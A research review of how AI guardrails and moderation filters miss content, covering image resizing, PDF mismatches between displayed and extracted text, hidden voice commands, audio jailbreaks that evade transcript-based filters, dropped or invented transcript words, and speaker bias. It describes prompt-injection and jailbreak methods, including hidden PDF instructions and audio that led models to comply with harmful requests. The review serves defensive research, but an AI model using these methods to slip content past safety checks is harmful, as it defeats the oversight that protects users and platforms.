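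If the guardrail and the main model get the same small copy of a picture, the detail lost in shrinking it can't affect the model. But if the main model gets the full-size picture, it may see harmful detail that the guardrail can't. A platform has the same problem when its moderator model checks a small copy and the public sees the original. Better reasoning wouldn't help the moderator, because the detail is missing from its copy.

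Exact collisions must be rare among ordinary uploads, because few pictures happen to be the right size. Even after the team resized 200 benchmark pictures to suit the method, it could make only 48 pairs, and only 8 of those had clearly legible marks. In ordinary pictures, the small copy of a faint pencil note will usually differ slightly from that of a blank sheet, so the proof doesn't apply, but the difference may still be too small for any real model to use.

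### Two versions of one PDF

A PDF page is a set of drawing instructions. It stores text as character codes, and a font contains the shape to draw for each code. A separate table can map each code to a letter, so that people can search the document, copy from it or use a screen reader. Software that displays the page draws the shapes, while a text extractor uses the table. The PDF standard doesn't require the shapes and the table to agree, so a page can show one word when an extractor returns another.

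This caused trouble well before language models. In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) misled three kinds of online service by altering the relationship between shapes and letters. In a reconstruction of the system that the networking conference INFOCOM used to assign reviewers, an author could steer a paper to a chosen reviewer. The plagiarism checker Turnitin gave copied papers a low similarity score. When the team submitted five well-known papers with mismatched text to search engines, Bing, Yahoo! and DuckDuckGo accepted them, but Google was not fooled.

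All of these services extracted text because OCR took too much computing. A paper can contain 50,000 to 75,000 characters, while its fonts contain only 100 to 2,000. Markwood and colleagues proposed running OCR only on the characters in the fonts and checking each shape against its supposed letter. In their tests, this was faster and more accurate than OCR on the whole document. But it checks only whether shapes match their letters, so it would miss invisible text in an ordinary font.

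Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, searched the whole PDF format for mismatches. They used a machine-readable version of the PDF standard to generate test files wherever the standard allowed different interpretations, then compared how various tools handled the files. They identified 25 distinct mismatches of four types, including 14 that they did not find in earlier work on PDFs and language models.

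| Type | Number | How the page and the extracted text differ |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 3 | The file declares different text for the visible words, and the extractor uses it |
| Hidden text | 11 | The extractor returns text that doesn't show on the page |
| Reading order | 3 | Every word is visible, but the extractor returns the words in another order |
| Font decoding | 8 | Font information is missing or incomplete, and the extractor recovers the wrong characters |

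A filter that removes invisible text can help only with the hidden-text type. In one of the paper's override examples, a page displays "SAFE" but the extractor returns "FRAUD", and the file contains no invisible text to remove.

Liu and Ming require that extracted text not add an important claim that the page lacks or contradicts, and not drop a claim that would change the result of the user's task. None of the 16 tools they tested always met both requirements. Among the ten tools that can both draw a page and extract its text, mismatches ranged from 9 for Adobe Acrobat to 22 for Pdfium. Acrobat's count is low partly because it sometimes returned an error instead of wrong text. Among the six tools that only extract text, mismatches ranged from 10 for LlamaParse, which is designed for use with language models, to 20 for PyPDF.

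Liu and Ming tested whether the wrong text reached a model by sending one-page documents to seven commercial services through their APIs in March 2026. They asked for a summary or a short answer and checked whether the reply used the extracted version. GPT-5.4 used it for 21 of the 25 mismatches and Gemini 3 for 12. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-Long and GLM-5.1 fell in between. A mismatch counted if it worked at least once in ten attempts, but nearly all of those that worked did so at least eight times. None of the 1,260 control runs without a mismatch produced the false text.

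The false text consisted of harmless claims and answers, so these figures measure what reached the model and ended up in its reply, not how often a model would obey a malicious instruction delivered the same way.

The software in front of the model seems to matter more than the model. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ a lot in ability, but the same 15 mismatches affected all three. GPT-5.4 was affected by 21 through OpenAI and 17 through Microsoft's Azure. Moving from the API to web chat raised the count for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 15 to 19 and lowered it for Gemini 3 from 12 to zero. Ollama and LM Studio, which run models on the user's own computer, passed on the wrong text for 16 and 17 mismatches respectively. Most of these models now have successors, and users can't tell from a successor's name whether the document software has changed too.

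This is a problem even for a service that uses text throughout. Liu and Ming made a four-page test document that produced a different result in each of the 16 tools. If a guardrail and a model's service use two of those tools, they can get different text from the same file, and approving one version is little evidence that the other is safe.

The researchers reported their findings to all seven vendors before submitting the paper and were still coordinating with them at publication. They don't treat the vendors' replies as confirmation that the products were affected.

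### Which reader gets the wrong version?

The person normally sees the drawn page. Whether the guardrail or the model gets something else depends on what each receives:

| The model receives | The guardrail checks extracted text | The guardrail checks page images |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | With the same extractor, both get the text that the person doesn't see. With different extractors, the guardrail may miss it too. | The guardrail and the person see the page, and neither sees what the model gets. |
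| Page images | The model and the person see the page, and the guardrail gets something else. | All three see the page, apart from differences in resizing. |
| Both | The guardrail misses anything that appears only on the page. | The guardrail misses anything that appears only in the extracted text. |

In a prompt injection, a user who asks for a summary of a supplier's contract can't object to a clause that doesn't appear on the page. In a jailbreak, a page could show a harmful request to a model that takes page images while the extractor passes harmless text to the filter.

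Giving the model both versions may not be safer, even though it could detect that they disagree. Deng and colleagues found that models tend to follow text when it contradicts a picture, which suggests that the model would often follow the extracted version. This is uncertain because Liu and Ming don't separately test models that receive both versions. A guardrail for such a model has to check both, since harmful content in either one can reach the model.

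Page images remove most of these mismatches as long as the service always uses them. None of the 25 mismatches affected Gemini's web chat in one-page documents, or when the researchers added harmless pages to bring the total to 40 or 80. At 120 pages, with the altered page at the end, 21 of the 25 affected it. The service had apparently switched from page images to extracted text without notifying the user. Testing it with a short document would not have revealed this problem.

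Liu and Ming suggest that the processing required is a likely reason. On their machine, drawing the pages of an academic paper and running OCR on them took more than 20 seconds on average. Page images also bring back the resizing problem, because small print may become illegible.

### Checking the file instead of the text

A service that can't practically render every page can look for signs of a mismatch in the file itself. Liu and Ming's scanner does this in under 0.3 seconds per paper. It recognises all 25 of their mismatches, but they wrote its rules for those 25, so this result doesn't show how often it would miss others.

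The researchers measured false alarms on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers. The scanner found strong signs of an override or hidden text in fewer than 0.5% of the files in either collection. Font problems were much more common in academic papers, at 6.81%. The researchers inspected 30 of these papers and found all of them harmless, with most of the problems caused by TeX, a typesetting system many scientists use. A university service that blocked every paper with a font problem would reject about one in 15. The researchers intend the scanner to pick out files for a closer check, which is more realistic than blocking them all.

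Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026), in *CrackedPDFs*, tested whether information from the file helps a detector recognise hidden prompt injections. They generated 29,322 one-page PDFs from 4,983 base documents. A third contained a hidden instruction, and the rest were clean or had harmless changes. Converting a PDF to plain text discards the words' positions, fonts and visibility. An instruction such as "leave out the second paragraph" might be an ordinary editor's note if it is visible on the page, but it is suspicious if it is hidden.

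They compared the detectors by F1, a score that combines misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect:

| Detector | What it received | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard, Meta's prompt-injection classifier | Extracted text | 0.390 |
| Better of two models trained on file structure | Structure only | 0.651 |
| Hybrid detector | Structure and extracted text | 0.960 |

PromptGuard caught a quarter of the hidden instructions. The hybrid missed 2 of 973 and raised false alarms on 78 of 1,946 harmless files (4%). Checking structure alone worked poorly because many harmless files had structural changes similar to those in the attacks.

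The comparison between PromptGuard and the hybrid is uneven, so PromptGuard's result can't be confidently attributed to the missing structure. The researchers had confirmed that the hidden instructions could be extracted, so the words were available and PromptGuard failed to recognise them as an attack. The hybrid had also trained on files from this benchmark, while PromptGuard was a general tool. A text-only classifier with the same training would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers tried one, and it got a perfect score, but it had partly learned to spot wording that their generator left behind, which they removed for the hybrid. It is therefore still unclear how much the structure adds to a well-trained text classifier.

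The hybrid also did poorly on ways of hiding text that were absent from its training data. In one such test, with instructions spelled out as acrostics, it ranked the altered file as more suspicious than the harmless version in only 42% of pairs, worse than guessing. All the files were synthetic, and none were scans. Thienpreecha and Subramanian therefore don't claim that the detector would work on real-world PDFs or against an attacker who knew about it.

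## What does a transcript leave out of a sound?

A recording stores no text, unlike a PDF, which usually stores its text in the file even if the page shows something else. A filter that checks speech through a transcript therefore depends on software to work out the words from the sound, and that software is built to ignore nearly everything else in the recording.

### From sound to words

Speech recognition in the voice assistants of the 2010s worked in stages. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) describes the version in Kaldi, a toolkit that many researchers and some companies used. The software first extracts features from a recording, in the form of a spectrogram like Whisper's. Ideally, these features keep what distinguishes speech sounds and drop the rest, including echo, background noise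 and the pitch of the voice. A neural network then estimates which speech sound occurs at each moment, and a search picks the most likely sequence of words. Whisper and similar recognisers use a single network for the last two stages.

Speech recognition is designed to even out the differences between voices so that it can find the words. *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contrasts it with speaker identification, which averages out the words to find what is particular to a voice.

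An audio-language model has no such step. *Heard but Not Heeded* (Koduru, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design, in which a projector converts the encoder's vectors into the form that the language model takes. The encoder is often derived from Whisper's, so a Whisper-based filter and the model it protects may start from similar vectors.

Koduru and colleagues used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, such as happy, sad and whispered. A simple classifier trained on the output of Whisper's last encoder layer identified the style about 83% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. So information about speaking style is still present when Whisper's decoder starts producing text, but the transcript leaves it out.

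### Hidden voice commands

Between 2015 and 2019, security researchers showed that voice assistants could detect commands in sounds that people didn't recognise as speech. According to Schönherr and colleagues, the earliest examples were so distorted that anyone nearby would have noticed them. Later ones could pass for noise, though an attentive listener might have become suspicious. One team used ultrasound, which microphones can pick up but people can't hear, and another hid commands in songs.

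Schönherr and colleagues hid commands in ordinary recordings, and the speech recogniser Kaldi transcribed the command in up to 98% of cases. When people wrote down what they heard, none of them identified a hidden command, and they understood the original speech as well as in the unmodified recordings. But the team had full access to the recogniser and fed it the files directly, so the 98% isn't a success rate for commands played aloud to a home device.

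Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, came closer to that situation. They attacked 12 speech and speaker recognition models without using knowledge of how the models worked. Seven were proprietary, including services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. Their attacks worked on all 12, with sounds that people heard as unintelligible noise, and some tests used real loudspeakers and microphones.

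The weakness was in the feature extraction, which can turn very different sounds into almost identical features, much as shrinking two different pictures can make them identical. Abdullah and colleagues therefore doubted that a more robust recogniser would help, because it would receive almost the same data from a clear command as from noise.

### When the recogniser works for the filter

In all of these experiments, the recogniser was the target, and anyone who read its transcript would have found the command. A harm classifier might still have passed it, since "open the front door" is harmless as text. The person in the room was the safeguard that failed, because they heard nothing to object to.

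In a design like GPT-4o's in 2024, the recogniser instead serves the filter, and a separate model acts on the sound. The transcript can now be the wrong reading. In a jailbreak, speech that is clear to a bystander can get past the filter if the recogniser fails to transcribe it correctly but the model still understands it.

Researchers have deliberately produced audio whose transcript is empty or misleading. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) made Whisper models return an empty transcript for over 97% of test speech. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) reports audio that led a model to comply with harmful requests even though a moderation service scored the audio's Whisper transcript near zero.

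A result like the second one could occur even if Whisper and the language model shared an encoder. Whisper's decoder is trained to transcribe the encoder's output, while the language model is trained to respond to it, so the same vectors can affect the two differently.

### The same words in another voice

A transcript can omit something important even when no one has tampered with the recording. *VoxSafeBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for speech models, includes requests that are harmless as text but unsafe from some speakers. In one, a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. In another, someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive off immediately.

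*Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) uses 70 questions that are harmless from an adult but risky from a child, each spoken in both an adult's and a child's voice. Even a perfect speech recogniser produces the same transcript for both versions, so a text filter either blocks the adult's question or passes the child's.

In *Beyond the Transcript*, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026) measured how much a recording adds to its words. They had a synthetic voice read transcripts aloud and asked models the same questions about the reading and the original. On questions about the recording as a whole, such as the speaker or the emotion, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% with the original, 28 percentage points higher than with the synthetic reading. On questions about patterns within the recording, such as which word the speaker stressed, it also scored 75% with the original,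 26 points higher. On questions about what someone said, the difference was about a point at most. These are general benchmarks rather than tests of harmful speech, but they suggest that a filter that reads only the transcript misses little when the harm is in the words and a great deal when it is in the delivery.

Weaker models use less of what a transcript leaves out. The 19 open models in the same study gained an average of only 10 points from the original recording on the first kind of question and 3 on the second. Koduru and colleagues report that Chroma-4B, an open voice model, described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including when the speaker was laughing. A text filter would make the same mistake and so would agree with the model.

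That agreement may not last. In Gemma-4 12B, a simple classifier reading an early layer identified the higher-pitched of two stretches of speech 98% of the time. The model's own answers were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing, so it had the information but didn't use it. Peng, Nuchged and Yao retrained a few layers of another open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and its score on stress and pitch questions rose from 34% to 78%. Such retraining, like an upgrade to full-size images, could make a harmless omission from the transcript dangerous.

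### Background sounds and overlapping voices

Transcripts also usually omit sounds other than speech. In one *VoxSafeBench* case, a user asks whether a physics explanation with sexual sounds in the background is suitable for teaching, and a transcript would contain only the explanation. This is one reason some guardrails, such as *AudioGuard* (2026), check the sound separately from the words.

Leaving background sounds out of a transcript can also cause false alarms. *AOR-Bench* (2026) collects speech that reads as harmful on its own but is harmless given the sounds around it. A threat shouted over the noise of a video game would be one example.

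When people talk at once, a recogniser often transcribes only one of them. *Who Spoke What When?* (2026) found that one system tended to transcribe the dominant speaker and skip the others, especially their short interjections. *Building a Production Greek-English Speech Recognizer* (2026) found that a recogniser in commercial use left out close to 40% of the words in overlapping speech from real English meetings and recovered only about 18% of what the second speaker said.

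Overlapping speech made up only about 3% of that company's meeting audio, so in ordinary use the loss is small. The loss matters more if someone deliberately creates the overlap. *VoxSafeBench* includes recordings in which a harmless request in the foreground covers an unsafe one in the background. A recogniser that transcribes only one voice could give the filter just the harmless request. The benchmark tests speech models rather than transcript filters, so this risk is an inference from the two results.

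A transcript can also keep the words but assign them to the wrong person. On *MS-Bench* (2026), heavy overlap between speakers raised word errors by 27 to 39 percentage points in all seven systems tested. The systems attributed 71–93% of the overlapping speech to someone, but only 31–63% to the correct speaker. On a platform that penalises individual accounts, the target of a threat could be blamed for making it.

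### Speech that goes missing

Researchers usually score speech recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text. This rate counts all errors equally, but they affect a filter differently. A filter may still recognise a threat when one word is wrong, but it can't check a sentence that is missing from the transcript.

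In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) show how far two recognisers with similar scores can differ. They streamed the same recordings to eleven current systems in October and November 2026. The researchers work for a company that makes dictation software and is developing its own recogniser. Most of their English recordings come from one speaker and only 16 are whispered messages, so they repeated the whispering test on 107 speakers who all read the same well-known passage. The table gives word error rates for some of the systems.

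| System | Normal speech, one speaker | Whispered, one speaker | Whispered, 107 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-Live-Transcribe | 7.3% | 8.8% | 2.1% |
| Zoom Scribe | 7.4% | 34.7% | 25.0% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 8.2% | 30.5% | 8.1% |
| Whisper, given all the audio | 8.3% | 10.1% | 11.5% |
| Whisper, behind a speech detector | 8.0% | 51.4% | 38.3% |

Nearly all of Zoom's extra errors on whispers are missing words, and they aren't spread evenly across messages. In the one-speaker test, each of the four systems that lost the most words had error rates of at least 50% on five or six of the 16 messages. A filter that relies on one of these systems would therefore receive usable text for most whispered messages but hardly any content for a few. AssemblyAI's models also dropped at least the last three words of four messages. These cuts are easy to overlook because the remaining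 text can look complete.

The last row of the table shows that the software around a recogniser can greatly affect the transcript. In this setup, a speech detector called Silero discarded any audio it didn't classify as speech before the recording reached Whisper. Silero classified only 37% of short stretches of whispering as speech. Another detector, TEN, classified 79% as speech and barely raised the error rate in the one-speaker test.

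Developers use these detectors because Whisper tends to write text when nobody is speaking. Without a detector, it did so on 6 of 10 clips of silence or background noise. It did so on none of them with Silero and on two with TEN. An OCR tool's confidence threshold involves the same trade-off.

The lost whisper endangers the main model if the service runs the detector only before the recogniser, because the model may then act on words that the filter never received. If the detector runs before both the recogniser and the model, neither gets the whisper.

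### More than one language

A language setting can remove speech just as thoroughly. Mansoor and colleagues joined clips in English and another language and streamed them to transcription systems set to English only. Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, Deepgram and the team's own installation of Whisper lost the other language in 86–99% of the recordings. OpenAI's two live transcription services and Meta's lost it in at most 20%. The clips came from different speakers with a short pause between them, so results might differ for people who switch languages mid-sentence. Still, a company that sets its moderation speech recogniser to English could miss most of what a bilingual user says in the other language, even though a multilingual model would understand it.

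Sometimes a transcript keeps the other language in a form that a classifier can't use. In about a third of the recordings that paired English with Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin, Deepgram wrote the non-English part in Latin letters, often as strings of similar-sounding syllables. With only English selected, Whisper translated that part into English in 18% of them. An accurate translation might help an English-language filter, although it counts as a failure under word error rate.

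For some dialects, no current recogniser solves the problem. On Emirati Arabic, every system in the test had a word error rate between 49% and 62%. Some of these errors arise because Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, but the systems also failed to recognise many words.

Noise can also make a transcript lose words. When a distant microphone recorded several people talking, error rates ranged from 39% to 95%, mostly because of missing words. Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of 100 such clips. A service has to decide what its filter does when it gets no answer. If the filter treats that as an empty transcript, the recording passes.

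### Words nobody said

A recogniser can also add words. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found invented content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts, and roughly 38% of those inventions were potentially harmful or misleading. On a platform with a million harmless voice messages a day, those rates would produce about 3,800 transcripts with potentially harmful or misleading inventions. A classifier would flag only some of them, but it would block people for words they never said.

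Most invented text is more ordinary than that, and the ordinary kind may be worse for a filter. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check the output of seven recognisers on 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. They chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so the share with invented text (21–44%, depending on the recogniser) is much higher than in normal use. On average, each recogniser's ten most common invented phrases accounted for 55% of its inventions. Typical ones were "you", "okay" and "thank you".

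A filter can still detect a threat if transcription adds "thank you" to it, but not if "thank you" replaces it. Mansoor and colleagues saw this kind of replacement with harmless speech, when Whisper transcribed the whole of two short Spanish clips as a stock phrase such as "Muchas gracias." No filter could sensibly block that transcript, because many harmless messages produce the same one.

Services also can't easily detect invented text afterwards. The best detector that Barański and colleagues tested on Whisper's output reached an F1 score of only 0.56.

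### Whose speech comes out wrong

Speech recognisers make more errors with some groups of speakers than with others. In 2020, researchers found that five commercial recognisers got an average of 35% of words wrong for Black Americans and 19% for white Americans. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) cites that result and reports a smaller gap in its own 2022 test, with average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers. The rates were 23% for Mexican American speakers and 21% for Yakama speakers. The test used word lists and had only four speakers per group.

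Newer recognisers make far fewer errors than those of 2020, but the gap between Black and white speakers remains. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine open models on Americans who all read from the same set of sentences, so differences in vocabulary can't explain the results. Black speakers had the highest error rate in every model. The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, got 8.5% of words wrong for Black speakers, about three times the 2.8% for white speakers.

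A larger model can also be worse for a particular accent. Whisper-large-v3 had an error rate of 19.0% on Indian-accented English, compared with 13.2% for the medium-sized Whisper and 7.8% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. About half of the large model's errors were added words. Most of these were repetitions or small grammatical words, but roughly one in eleven changed the meaning. In one case, the model transcribed a suggestion to "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens".

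Recording conditions can change which speakers a model mistranscribes, and a test on clean recordings would miss these effects. When Ginjala and colleagues inserted long silences, Whisper-large-v3's error rate for speakers from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%, while the rate for Indian-accented speech fell. Moderate noise raised Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's error rate for Indian accents from 7.8% to 11.3%, but not for Canadian ones.

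None of these studies ran a moderation filter on the transcripts, so they don't show how many misses or false alarms the errors cause. The errors probably increase misses, because abuse in a dialect that the recogniser garbles is more likely to get through. The people targeted by that abuse often speak the dialect too. False alarms are harder to predict, because a random error seldom turns a harmless sentence into a harmful one. When one does, the speaker bears the consequences and may have no idea what the transcript contains.

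Better transcripts would fix only part of this. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) replaced automatic transcripts with annotator-corrected ones. The text classifiers became more accurate overall, but their false-alarm rate on speech that mentioned particular groups hardly changed. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (2026), a study of moderation on a video and live-streaming platform, found that training could make a model better at general perception tasks such as transcription but worse at moderation. A company that chooses its speech recogniser by word error rate alone could therefore get more accurate transcripts and still block people for naming the group they belong to.

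## Does a guard that takes the raw input do better?

A guard that takes the raw file avoids the information loss of transcription and captioning, but it may be a worse classifier than the text filter it replaces. A fair test would give both the same files and equal training, then count misses and false alarms separately for ordinary and adversarial content. A few studies of speech come close to this, but there is very little comparable work on images.

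When the harm is in the words, guards given a transcript have so far done about as well as guards given the audio, and sometimes better, even though a transcript loses the voice and background sound. For images, results vary so much between guards that training seems to matter more than whether the guard receives pixels or text.

### One classifier, two inputs

The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from *Seamless* (2023), Meta's report on its speech translation models, which introduced a classifier for toxic speech called MuTox. MuTox uses a family of encoders called SONAR, which turn spoken and written sentences into the same kind of list of numbers. Three small layers then classify the sentence as toxic or not. The researchers could therefore run the same classifier on a recording and on Whisper's transcript of it.

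*MuTox* (Costa-jussà, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) extended the dataset to 30 languages and repeated the comparison. In the table, AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a random toxic clip above a random clean one, so guessing would get 0.5. Recall is the share of toxic clips caught.

| Test | Speech, 2023 | Transcript, 2023 | Speech, 2024 | Transcript, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
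| AUC, trained only on English and Spanish | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| AUC, trained on all the languages | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Recall at a fixed precision, trained on all | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

The first row is a zero-shot test, where the classifier had no toxicity training in the test languages. Speech input did better on this test in 2023 but no longer led in the 2024 version. With training in every language, the two inputs had nearly equal AUC in both years.

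Guards that read transcripts had higher recall than guards that took the raw audio. *Seamless* puts the advantage at over 8%, though the averages it reports differ by five points. In 2024 the difference was ten points. To compare recall fairly, the researchers set each threshold so that the same share of flagged clips was toxic. For most languages that share was only about 30%. A service that blocks clips automatically would need a much stricter threshold, and guards that take raw audio could have higher recall there.

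The averages also hide large differences between languages. In the 2024 test, the classifier caught 67% of toxic English clips from transcripts and 23% from speech. For Dutch, it caught 52% from transcripts and 84% from speech. Costa-jussà and colleagues suggest that transcription quality varies with how hard each language is to pronounce and write. English transcripts probably also benefited from the training data, which included nearly 22,000 written English comments.

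Two features of the test favour transcripts. Text classifiers chose most of the candidate clips by scoring their transcripts, so clips with harmless words spoken in a menacing voice were unlikely to be selected as likely toxic, a bias Costa-jussà and colleagues acknowledge. And an encoder designed to represent spoken and written sentences similarly may well discard tone, in which case the "speech" version could not have used it either.

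DeToxy, an English dataset from 2021, gave more support to classifying audio directly. According to Costa-jussà and colleagues, classifiers that used no transcript had their largest advantage over text classifiers in its results on recordings unlike their training data. But DeToxy also used text classifiers to estimate how much toxicity the recordings contained.

### False alarms when a speaker mentions a group

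Even if sound doesn't help a classifier catch more toxic speech, it might stop the classifier from flagging harmless speech. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, the 2024 study that corrected transcripts by hand, tested this on 1,954 English and Spanish clips from the MuTox dataset. The study relabelled every clip for toxicity and for mentions of groups such as women or Muslims.

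They compared four classifiers. One was a word list, and another, Detoxify, was a neural network trained only on text. The other two were versions of MuTox trained on both speech and text. When judging a clip, one version received only the transcript, while the other received both the transcript and the sound.

The version with sound raised fewer false alarms when a clip mentioned a group than when it didn't, while the transcript version raised more. For clips that mentioned Muslims, the version with sound had no false alarms. It was still biased, because its false-alarm rate rose for clips that mentioned Black people and rose further for clips that mentioned white people.

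It also had the lowest F1 score of the four classifiers. Since its precision was well above the transcript version's, its lower F1 means it caught fewer toxic clips. Some of its advantage on false alarms may therefore come from flagging fewer clips overall.

Detoxify received only transcripts, yet it also had a low false-alarm rate that fell when a clip mentioned a group. On the clips that the annotators couldn't classify, Detoxify and the MuTox version with sound both raised no alarms, but there were only about 48 such clips. A model trained on speech and text therefore seems to do worse on group mentions if it later loses access to the speech, while a model that only ever had text may not have this problem. This is a narrower conclusion than "sound reduces bias". The researchers describe the work as exploratory and ran no significance tests.

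### Have newer voice models changed this?

These classifiers are small and old by the standards of 2026. Current voice models could in principle judge the words and the delivery together, but whether they do depends on the model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared speech models with pipelines that transcribed the audio and passed the text to the same underlying language model. Ultravox was almost indistinguishable from its pipeline, but Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The pipelines did better than the speech models when there was background noise.

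A guard built on a model like Ultravox would make much the same decisions as a transcript filter, even though it takes raw audio. The audio is only useful if the guard has been trained to use it.

Later work found more systems that do. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) tested decisions that ought to change with the speaker's voice. A pipeline that passed Whisper's output to a text model made nearly the same decisions from the audio as from a transcript (a shift of 0.01). Eleven systems that take audio directly shifted more, and eight of them also passed a stricter test. Adding tags for emotion and background sounds to the transcript produced a shift of about 0.06, though the uncertainty range reached zero. Such tags might give an existing text filter some of the information it lacks, but the systems tested were general assistants, not guards.

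A good enough written description can convey much of what matters in a sound. *AOR-Bench*, a collection of recordings in which background sound makes alarming speech harmless, used language models to check that each case was harmless. The models worked without the audio, from the spoken words and a written description of the background. A real text filter would need software that could produce such a description from the sound.

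### Testing AudioGuard's claim

*AudioGuard*, published in April 2026, reports the largest recent result in favour of guards that take raw audio. It presents a guardrail with two parts. One analyses the waveform to detect children's voices, the voices of over 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire. The other transcribes the speech with Whisper and classifies the text. Simple rules combine their outputs, so a service can block, for example, misinformation spoken in a public figure's voice.

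Across seven test sets, this guardrail averaged 0.871 accuracy. Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio, which received the raw audio and acted as judges, averaged 0.740 and 0.672. An answer counted as correct only if it was right about both the sound and the content.

So this isn't a contest between sound and text. The winner relies on a transcript for everything to do with words, while the losers take the raw input. The paper also reports how often each system was right about the content alone, which is more useful here:

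| Test set | Text classifier on transcripts | Gemini 3 on audio | GPT-Audio on audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.846 |
| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs voices | 0.959 | 0.902 | 0.876 |
| Nemotron-Audio | 0.862 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| Jailbreak-AudioBench | 0.895 | 0.902 | 0.903 |
| Omni-SafetyBench | 0.849 | 0.849 | 0.916 |
| AdvWave | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |

On the first three sets, the text classifier matched or beat both judges. This is at least partly because the researchers had trained the classifier on their own categories, while the judges had only a prompt. Training on imperfect transcripts also helped, raising the classifier's accuracy on the first set from 0.902 to 0.936. On the last three sets, which test adversarial audio, the transcript did about as well as the raw sound, except on Omni-SafetyBench, where GPT-Audio was ahead.

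When the researchers built AudioSafetyBench, they kept only harmful clips that an ordinary transcript filter had missed, which makes any existing transcript filter look bad. Yet their own text classifier labelled 94–96% of the clips in the first two sets correctly from a transcript. Most of the transcripts must have contained the words needed to identify the harm, and the original filter had failed to recognise it. A company that saw those misses might have bought an audio model when it needed a better text classifier.

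Most of the gap in the joint scores comes from recognising voices. On the first set, Gemini 3 scored 0.357 both on sound alone and on sound and content together. The judges were prompted to name any celebrity they heard, and the scoring software accepted only an exact match, so a model that declined to identify someone by voice would have been marked wrong. AudioGuard's detector was instead trained to pick voices from a fixed list. The published prompt also has no field for sounds such as gunfire, so it isn't clear how the judges were supposed to report them.

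Some of the scores contradict the stated metric. If an answer needs both parts to be right, the joint score can't be higher than the score for either part. On the ElevenLabs set, AudioGuard's joint score is 0.890 but its sound-only score is 0.790. On clips without speech, where only the sound counts, its joint score is 0.876, while its sound-only score is 0.815 in the text and 0.875 in the table. The 0.815 may be a misprint. The judges' scores have the same problem. On the clips without speech, Gemini 3's joint score is 0.749 and its sound-only score is 0.573. On Nemotron-Audio, all three systems have joint scores above their content-only scores. The paper doesn't explain these discrepancies.

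The ranking probably holds despite these errors. Cutting every impossible joint score to the lowest score reported for one of its parts gives averages of 0.84 for AudioGuard, 0.69 for Gemini 3 and 0.59 for GPT-Audio. A simpler check is to leave out AudioSafetyBench, which the researchers built themselves. On the other four test sets, AudioGuard averages 0.876, Gemini 3 0.836 and GPT-Audio 0.823. A four-point lead over Gemini 3 is believable for a trained system against a prompted one, but it is far smaller than the 13-point lead in the headline result.

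AudioGuard also reports a shorter delay, 1.4 seconds compared with 3.2 for Gemini 3 and 2.5 for GPT-Audio. But the researchers ran it on their own graphics card and reached the other two over the internet.

There is still a good case for adding a sound detector, because a company can run one alongside its existing text filter to catch a short list of cues that transcripts leave out. These results give no reason to replace the text filter.

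### Pictures of ordinary content

To test whether a guard does better with raw images, a study would give the same pictures to three guards, one as pixels, one as captions and one as OCR text. Studies of image guards rarely include the caption and OCR versions. *SafeVision* (2025), for instance, compares its guard with other image guards, image classifiers and a commercial image service.

Memes are the main exception, because their text is easy to separate from the picture. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) trained several classifiers on one collection of memes. CLIP was right 74.1% of the time when given only the text and 80.3% when given only the image. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, given both, was right 83.9% of the time. These comparisons are uneven, because CLIP can read some of the words in the image and the Qwen model is much larger than CLIP. Still, the result agrees with the earlier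 meme studies that a classifier given only a meme's words loses some accuracy.

Outside memes, a guard that accepts pictures may still judge them poorly. *SingGuard* (2026) tested guards on pictures with no text and measured their F1 scores. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 0.83 on pornography, 0.19 on violence and 0.0025 on weapons, so it detected almost none of the weapons. A captioner that named the object, followed by a word list, would probably have scored higher on weapons, but nobody tested this.

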